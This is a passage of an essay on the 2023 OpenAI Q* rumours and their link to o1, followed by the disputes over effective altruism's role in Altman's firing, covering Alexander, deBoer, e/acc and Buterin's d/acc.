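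Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, made a similar guess, based on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. As Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* explains, AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate which side was ahead. It simulated thousands of continuations before choosing a move. According to The Decoder's summary of Fan's idea, a language model would explore possible lines of thought in much the same way.

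A puzzle that Understanding AI gave to GPT-4 shows why search is needed. Fifteen wedding guests had to sit at five tables, and many refused to sit with certain others. GPT-4 filled three tables sensibly and then got stuck, because the remaining guests could not share the last two. None of its choices was a mistake on its own. It needed to go back and try a different arrangement but had no good way to do so.

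### Why mathematics is good training ground

AlphaGo could learn from games against itself because the rules determine who has won. Most tasks for a language model have no such test. Nobody can automatically mark an essay as correct, and if people must check every attempt, training becomes slow and expensive. A computer can mark attempts at a mathematical problem with a known answer, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from those that succeed. Mowshowitz wrote in AI #40 that if Fan was right, definite right answers were probably crucial to the system's success.

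OpenAI had been working on this for two years. Understanding AI describes a 2021 system in which one model wrote 100 solutions to each school math problem and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one it rated highest. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger without one.

A right answer can still come from faulty reasoning, so OpenAI next trained a verifier to judge individual steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, including Sutskever, reported in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* that this method solved 78 per cent of a representative sample from MATH, a set of harder problems. However, the method required people to judge 800,000 individual steps, an expense that automatic checking avoids. As Understanding AI noted, OpenAI was still paying people to do this in May 2023, so any breakthrough in replacing them would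 have had to be recent.

### The dismissals and Mowshowitz's confusion

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told people to ignore "the deluge of nonsense" about Q*. He thought it was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning, which every leading lab was working on. He said OpenAI had hired Noam Brown from Meta more or less for that purpose. Brown had built programs that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, and had said publicly in June that he would try to make such methods general.

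Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of claims about AI, went much further. In Mowshowitz's summary, she called the whole story lies and hype, and demanded proof that Q* was what people said. He praised her for consistently rejecting Altman, Sutskever and the old board, but complained about her name-calling. Her demand for proof was reasonable, since Reuters had not seen the letter. LeCun's dismissal was better informed, because he explained what the project probably was, and his guess was close to Lambert's and Fan's.

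Mowshowitz wrote that he was confused and must be missing something. After questioning GPT-4 about Q-learning, he still had no idea how the method would scale, or why success at school mathematics should be either frightening or promising. He reasoned that mathematics has a fixed set of components, so a language model could break a problem into small pieces and leave the rest to Q-learning. Combining reinforcement learning with language models made sense to him, but he did not see how such a system could be efficient in messier domains, or how it would beat existing methods where many agents interact.

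He also did not investigate much further, because he did not want to work out something dangerous in public by accident. He was unlikely to give anything important away, since Lambert and Understanding AI had already explained so much from published papers.

### From Q* to o1

Altman said little more in 2024. Futurism quoted him as saying of this line of research, "We haven't cracked the code yet." In July, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project code-named Strawberry, formerly called Q*, to improve its models' reasoning. Two people told Reuters they had seen demonstrations earlier that year in which Q* answered difficult science and mathematics questions that the commercial models of the time could not.

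OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and press reports identified it as Strawberry. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to "think productively using its chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 per cent of problems in the AIME, a maths contest for strong American school pupils, compared with 12 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

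The connection between Q* and o1 comes from journalists' sources. OpenAI has confirmed the general approach of reinforcement learning on written reasoning, but when it announced o1 it did not mention Q* or say that the model used Q-learning, A* or an AlphaGo-style search.

The method OpenAI did describe was simpler than the guesses of 2023. The model writes one long chain of thought and corrects itself as it goes. Sequoia Capital, in its notes to a podcast with o1's developers, says that backtracking and self-correction emerged when the model had more time to think. Understanding AI had noted in 2023 that GPT-4 could backtrack by adding more text, but expected that this would not scale well. Fan and Lambert were right that OpenAI would combine language models with reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, but they seem to have been wrong that it would need an explicit tree.

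In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it did not answer the sixth and last problem. Alex Wei, who worked on the model, told Scientific American that he belonged to a team called MathGen. Reuters had reported in 2023 that OpenAI merged its "Math Gen" and "Code Gen" teams to work on reasoning. The shared name suggests some continuity but does not show that the Olympiad model descends from Q*. Willison quotes one of the model's developers, who wrote that o1 thought for seconds and the new model for hours. The developer also recalled that AI companies were still testing their models on grade-school problems in 2024.

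In a June 2023 comment quoted by Understanding AI, Noam Brown wrote that a general version of his search methods might make answers 1,000 times slower and more expensive. He thought people might still pay that much for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

### Which doubts held up

Mowshowitz was right to doubt that Q* had much to do with the firing. He was also right about the encryption rumour, since later reporting described Q* as a method for better reasoning and described nothing that could break a cipher. The market's 40 per cent probability of a significant advance now looks too low, if Reuters was right that Q* became Strawberry.

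His doubt about scaling has held up worst. He treated arithmetic as an easy domain whose lessons might not apply elsewhere, but o1 improved at programming and science as well as mathematics. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the Olympiad model also relied on general-purpose techniques that extend far beyond contest problems. One of Reuters' sources said that researchers were optimistic about the school-level results. Those researchers understood the significance of the results better than Mowshowitz did, though he had said that he was missing something.

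LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the idea that they would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" and argued for systems that learn to predict the physical world. Success in mathematics shows that work he had described as old news in 2023 could lead to very large gains, but it does not settle that dispute, because few real-world tasks have an answer that a computer can check.

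Mowshowitz's narrower doubt, about Q-learning, is harder to judge because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Q* used it. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, a program that learned Go by Q-learning and played about as well as AlphaGo with limited computing power. As in the algebra example above, Q-learning passes value back from later steps to earlier ones, so a program that starts with every estimate at zero has nothing to pass back until it earns a reward. QZero's designers got round this by first training it directly on the results of finished games. QZero shows that Q-learning can handle a game as complex as Go, but Go has only two players and fixed rules, and Mowshowitz had asked about many agents in a complex domain.

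## AI #40: the blame put on effective altruism

Some people blamed Q* for the firing, but many more blamed effective altruism. They said the directors believed in AI risk and had removed a successful chief executive because he was moving too fast. By AI #40, Mowshowitz was writing less about OpenAI than about the anger this story had caused. He called the fortnight "brutal" for anyone covering AI, and thought many of the claims he kept reading about it were flatly wrong, largely because of a well-run media campaign.

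### Why critics blamed the movement

The story had some basis. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Toner and McCauley had both worked in the EA movement. They were two of the board's three independent directors after LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left in March 2023. Toner's seat had first gone to Open Philanthropy, an EA-aligned foundation, in return for its support when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit.

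The movement also had a bad name already. A jury had recently convicted its most famous follower, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. On the Monday after the firing, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the two companies' troubles, though he admitted that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed to OpenAI's. He quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who said that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.)

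Armstrong qualified his claim with an "if", but others did not. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and their misapplication of it, could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. After Altman's return, Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, declared the movement the loser. He wrote that OpenAI was founded on EA's principles and that its board consisted of EA enthusiasts.

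That description of the board was wrong. In *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, Lovely checked a similar claim by the news site Semafor that D'Angelo had "deep ties" to the movement. Semafor's evidence was that D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and voiced similar worries about AI. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Lovely found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. None of the long-standing effective altruists he asked thought D'Angelo was one. Semafor's only evidence for linking Sutskever to the movement was his views on AI, and Lovely pointed out that Alan Turing had worried about intelligent machines too.

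Lovely was equally critical of OpenAI, which had claimed before the firing that none of its directors were effective altruists. But Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes, and could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo. Both men had co-founded companies worth billions of dollars, so EA's supposed inexperience in business cannot explain the board's mistakes either.

### "It's a Who?"

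Mowshowitz discussed the hostility in a section of AI #40 called "It's a Who?". He had never been an effective altruist and had criticised the movement at length, most recently in a review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried. But he thought that in some circles, especially on Twitter, EA had become a "folk devil", a group that people blame for whatever they fear, and that many of the attacks were unrelated to anything effective altruists had done. Some critics even complained about things the movement did unusually well, such as proposing concrete responses to problems.

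His explanation was that people use their political enemy's name for anything they dislike or that differs from their own position. If a group openly takes a side, its opponents at least know which names to call it. Effective altruists mostly try to avoid taking sides and do whatever works, so each side notices that they don't look like its own members and assumes they belong to the other. A group can also protect itself by staying well out of politics, but that was no longer possible after the events at OpenAI.

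This is a good account of why people with opposite politics disliked the same movement, but it fits the attacks on the board less well. Khosla could be angry with Toner without mistaking her for a political enemy, because she had voted to dismiss the head of a company he had invested in.

### Alexander and deBoer

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had collected the contradictory charges in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. Socialists saw effective altruists as ruthless capitalists, Silicon Valley as authoritarian bureaucrats, the right as "woke", and the left as fascists. Alexander answered with a list of achievements, above all about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. For this figure, he combined the Against Malaria Foundation's count of 185,000 deaths prevented with an estimate for a second charity, which could prevent a death for about $5,000. At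 that price, donations of $100 million a year would save 20,000 people.

He estimated that all EA charities together currently save about 50,000 lives a year. Ending all deaths in the United States from guns, AIDS and melanoma, and preventing an attack on the scale of 11 September every year, would save about 44,000. He thought backing Bankman-Fried and bungling Altman's dismissal were minor mistakes by comparison.

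Mowshowitz thought Alexander had shown very well how the charges contradicted each other, but he called the rest a "full partisan-style defense" and advised reading it as one, because some of the claimed achievements stretched the evidence. He also conceded that several of the charges could be true together, since a movement can be elitist and too fond of billionaires and also have a problem with fraud like Bankman-Fried's. He thought these faults, if anything, tend to go together.

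One item on Alexander's list helped the critics. He credited the movement with two seats on OpenAI's board and with majority control of the company "for one wild weekend". He was partly joking, but a majority required counting Sutskever and D'Angelo as effective altruists or their allies. He admitted in a footnote he was not sure how to count D'Angelo.

Pablo (2023) shared the essay on the EA Forum, where a commenter called elifland made the more basic objection that Alexander had shown the movement had done some very good things, but not that its overall effect was good. According to surveys, elifland wrote, most of its leaders and most committed members probably thought that the gravest threats to humanity's future mattered most, and many of them put AI first. If they are right, the malaria figures cannot show whether the movement has done good overall, because its effect on AI, good or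 bad, could matter more. Alexander later admitted a mistake, which addressed part of this criticism.

The writer Freddie deBoer attacked the movement's basic idea. In *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, he argued that everyone who sincerely gives to charity wants to do it well, so this aim cannot define a philosophy. In his view, EA stands out for its stranger ideas, such as an argument for driving predators to extinction to spare their prey, or a fixation on apocalyptic AI. He wrote that its defenders advertise effective charity and then deliver these ideas. He wanted to drop the movement but keep providing malaria nets.

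Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, noting in the subtitle that many alcoholics want to quit in principle but only some join Alcoholics Anonymous. As Mowshowitz summarised the reply, anyone can do to any set of beliefs what deBoer did to EA. The critic gives no credit for the parts everyone accepts, calling them trivial, and then objects that not everyone accepts the rest.

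Alexander had the better of this exchange on charity. Even if most people agree that donations should go where they do the most good, that agreement alone had not paid for the nets. DeBoer could still be right that donors could fund such work without the rest of EA's ideas, and Alexander's figures do not show how much of it would have happened anyway. *In defence of effective altruism*, by the economist who blogs as John Q (2023), starts from the same observation as deBoer but draws the opposite conclusion. He noted that most economic research on welfare and aid already takes EA's premise for granted, and saw this as a reason to defend the idea from the reputation of its followers.

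### Effective accelerationism and the extinction poll

Mowshowitz was much harsher about effective accelerationism (e/acc). He described it as increasingly "enraged, radicalized and absolutist", and said its leading members often would not admit any downside to the fastest possible progress. Some of them, including the movement's founder, equated concern about AI with terrorism, and others equated any regulation of AI with future totalitarianism. He had come to see e/acc as the "Waluigi" to EA's Luigi, a reference to Luigi's spiteful double in Nintendo's games, because he thought it existed mainly to oppose EA.

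Mowshowitz admitted that some of the people worried about AI had behaved badly too, but refused to call the two sides equal. He also warned readers not to treat the accelerationists' behaviour as evidence about the risk, because he would have expected them to lose their tempers that fortnight even if AI were perfectly safe.

The same issue discussed a Twitter poll of people who identified with e/acc, run by Daniel Eth, a researcher who writes about AI risk. Most gave what Mowshowitz considered the reasonable answer, but about 11 per cent chose the one in favour of human extinction. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, thought 200 such votes were a lot. Mowshowitz pointed to the more than 1,000 votes against extinction and was unsure whether 11 per cent was high or low.

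If 200 votes made up 11 per cent, about 1,800 people had voted. A random sample of that size would probably come within 1.5 percentage points of the true figure, but these voters were people who happened to see Eth's post and cared enough to answer. Nothing stopped jokers or opponents of e/acc from voting for extinction. The poll shows that some people were willing to click on that answer, but not what share of the movement meant it. It does not support the idea that most of e/acc's followers want humanity to end.

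A reader on LessWrong, quoting Mowshowitz's own complaint about accelerationists' smears, asked for more hesitation before accusing people of wanting "omnicide". The reader's example was a remark by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, that humanity is "a small stepping stone, not the last one" on the universe's path to greater complexity. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had treated this as approval of extinction, but the reader replied that Schmidhuber had said nothing of the kind.

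Another reader answered that Schmidhuber's remark would imply human extinction if you also believed that more complex beings will take control of the future and that humans will not survive losing it. This reader believed both but accepted that Schmidhuber might not. Others looked up his interviews. In one from earlier in 2023, he had said that the AI arms race was nowhere near as great a threat as nuclear weapons. Elsewhere he had predicted that advanced AIs would be about as interested in us as we are in ants, and that their lack of interest would protect us. He seems not to care much whether humans stay in charge, which is alarming, but the first reader was right to insist that this is different from wanting them dead.

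### Buterin's bright spot

Mowshowitz's "bright spot" of the fortnight was Vitalik Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The essay, about 10,000 words long by Fortune's (2023) count, replied to the "techno-optimist manifesto" of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought its direction mattered as well as its speed, and that AI was a special case because it might replace humans as the dominant species and could even kill everyone.

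Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted society to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people, rather than those that make it easier to attack them. He compared the result to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive without a strong central government. His examples included air filters and quick vaccines against pandemics, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are. He also praised Community Notes, Twitter's fact-checking system, which favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve.

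People worried about AI liked Buterin's care and his frankness about the risk of extinction. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen praised him for not forcing everything into one simple doctrine, but noted that he never said how markets would have to change to reward defensive work. Mowshowitz thought the "acc" in the name and Buterin's record as a builder were enough to win over accelerationists. Andreessen himself recommended the essay.

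Yet Buterin described d/acc as "a re-branding" of differential technology development, an idea from effective altruist literature. Accelerationists were praising an EA idea in the same two weeks that some of them were comparing EA to terrorism. This supports Mowshowitz's claim about labels better than any example he gave in "It's a Who?".

Mowshowitz agreed with nearly all of d/acc as a policy for technologies other than AGI and thought it good advice for an individual AI company, but he objected to its approach to AGI. Buterin had considered letting one group build AGI first, but that group might become a kind of world government. In polls Buterin ran on social media, majorities preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly in all nine cases. Mowshowitz replied that the world would face the same choice after ten years.

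The alternative was for many groups to build AGI at once and keep each other in check. Buterin doubted that this balance would last, because he knew from Ethereum how much effort it takes to prevent concentration. The share of the network running on its most popular software had fallen from over 70 per cent to under 45 only because people worked at it. Even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs might leave humans as their pets.

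Buterin himself hoped that people would merge with AI, first through tools that work closely with their users, then through brain implants, and perhaps eventually by copying minds onto computers. If humans took part in every step of a decision, he argued, they would have less reason to hand the planning over to machines. Mowshowitz did not see why this would last either. If one company keeps people involved in every decision and they slow it down, a rival that lets its AI act alone will win, and the first company will come under pressure to remove them. Buterin had made the same point about civilisations that insist on human control. Merging avoids this problem only if the human part keeps adding something that a machine alone could not, and Buterin gave no reason to expect that.

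A LessWrong reader found a related weakness. Buterin was encouraged that people had used newer technology to fix problems caused by older technology, such as smog and the damaged ozone layer. But people had years to notice those problems, and they might not get a second try with a superintelligent AI.

Buterin later moved some way towards these critics. According to ChainCatcher (2025), in a January 2025 essay he proposed legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a way to impose a global "soft pause" by cutting available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. This goes well beyond choosing good technologies to speed up. A pause would give the world time in an emergency, but somebody would need the authority to order it, which is awkward for a philosophy of decentralisation. The Chinese translation of the same essay (Buterin, 2025) also reports progress on open-source vaccines,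 indoor air quality and prediction markets, parts of d/acc that Mowshowitz had never disputed. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), an interview published by Andreessen's firm, discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

### How much of the blame was fair

Buterin had also criticised the old board, for reasons that had little to do with its members' beliefs. He called OpenAI's structure "an abject failure" because it let a few unaccountable people make crucial decisions based on secret information. He saw the same fault in many other plans to save the world.

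This criticism does apply to the effective altruists who had helped to put Toner on the board. In AI #39, Mowshowitz had passed on a point by Cate Hall, who writes about AI risk, that getting the seats had been a very large sacrifice for anyone who did not think OpenAI was otherwise good for the world. If the new board failed to restrain Altman, years of strategy by some wealthy donors would have made no sense. Mowshowitz later judged that Altman effectively controlled the company. By that judgement the strategy failed, and the movement had given OpenAI money and credibility in exchange for a check that did not work.

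Some of the sharpest criticism came from the EA Forum. One commenter accused the movement of trying to "play politics" with Altman. In the commenter's account, it had backed him without good reason to trust him and avoided criticising OpenAI in public, and then its members on the board had fired him without warning. The commenter was unsure whether the lesson was to play politics better or to rely more on principle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to EA-linked groups, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility" of voluntary governance schemes inspired by EA and that the world should not rely on them.

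These criticisms concern a failed strategy, whereas the popular charge was that effective altruists had tried to destroy OpenAI. That charge was still circulating in 2025, when Keach Hagey opened her account of the firing with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned his friend Altman about them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, Thiel said that they had taken over the company and convinced half its staff, and that "the safety people" would destroy it. Mowshowitz did not doubt that Thiel had said and believed this, but called the story false and unrelated to the firing. He allowed only that such warnings might have contributed by making Altman suspicious enough to mislead the board and try to force Toner out.

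That connection is Mowshowitz's inference, but there is some evidence that EA worried OpenAI's managers. According to a LessWrong commenter's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, about two days before the firing Sutskever saw senior colleagues write in a Slack channel that EA was the real problem and that the company had to shed its associations with EA. If so, EA's reputation was part of the dispute before it became public.

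Mowshowitz went too far in the other direction when he wrote that the firing was not about "the safety people" at all. A reader of *OpenAI #12* objected that one of the lies Hagey reported was about the internal safety board. Directors who feared what AI might do had more reason than most to object to being misled about that board. Toner's and McCauley's beliefs may well have influenced how seriously they took Altman's conduct, but the complaint that started the process came from Sutskever and was about honesty.

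The movement's connection with OpenAI's board continued after the defeat. Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, is on Alexander's 2023 list as a self-identified effective altruist.
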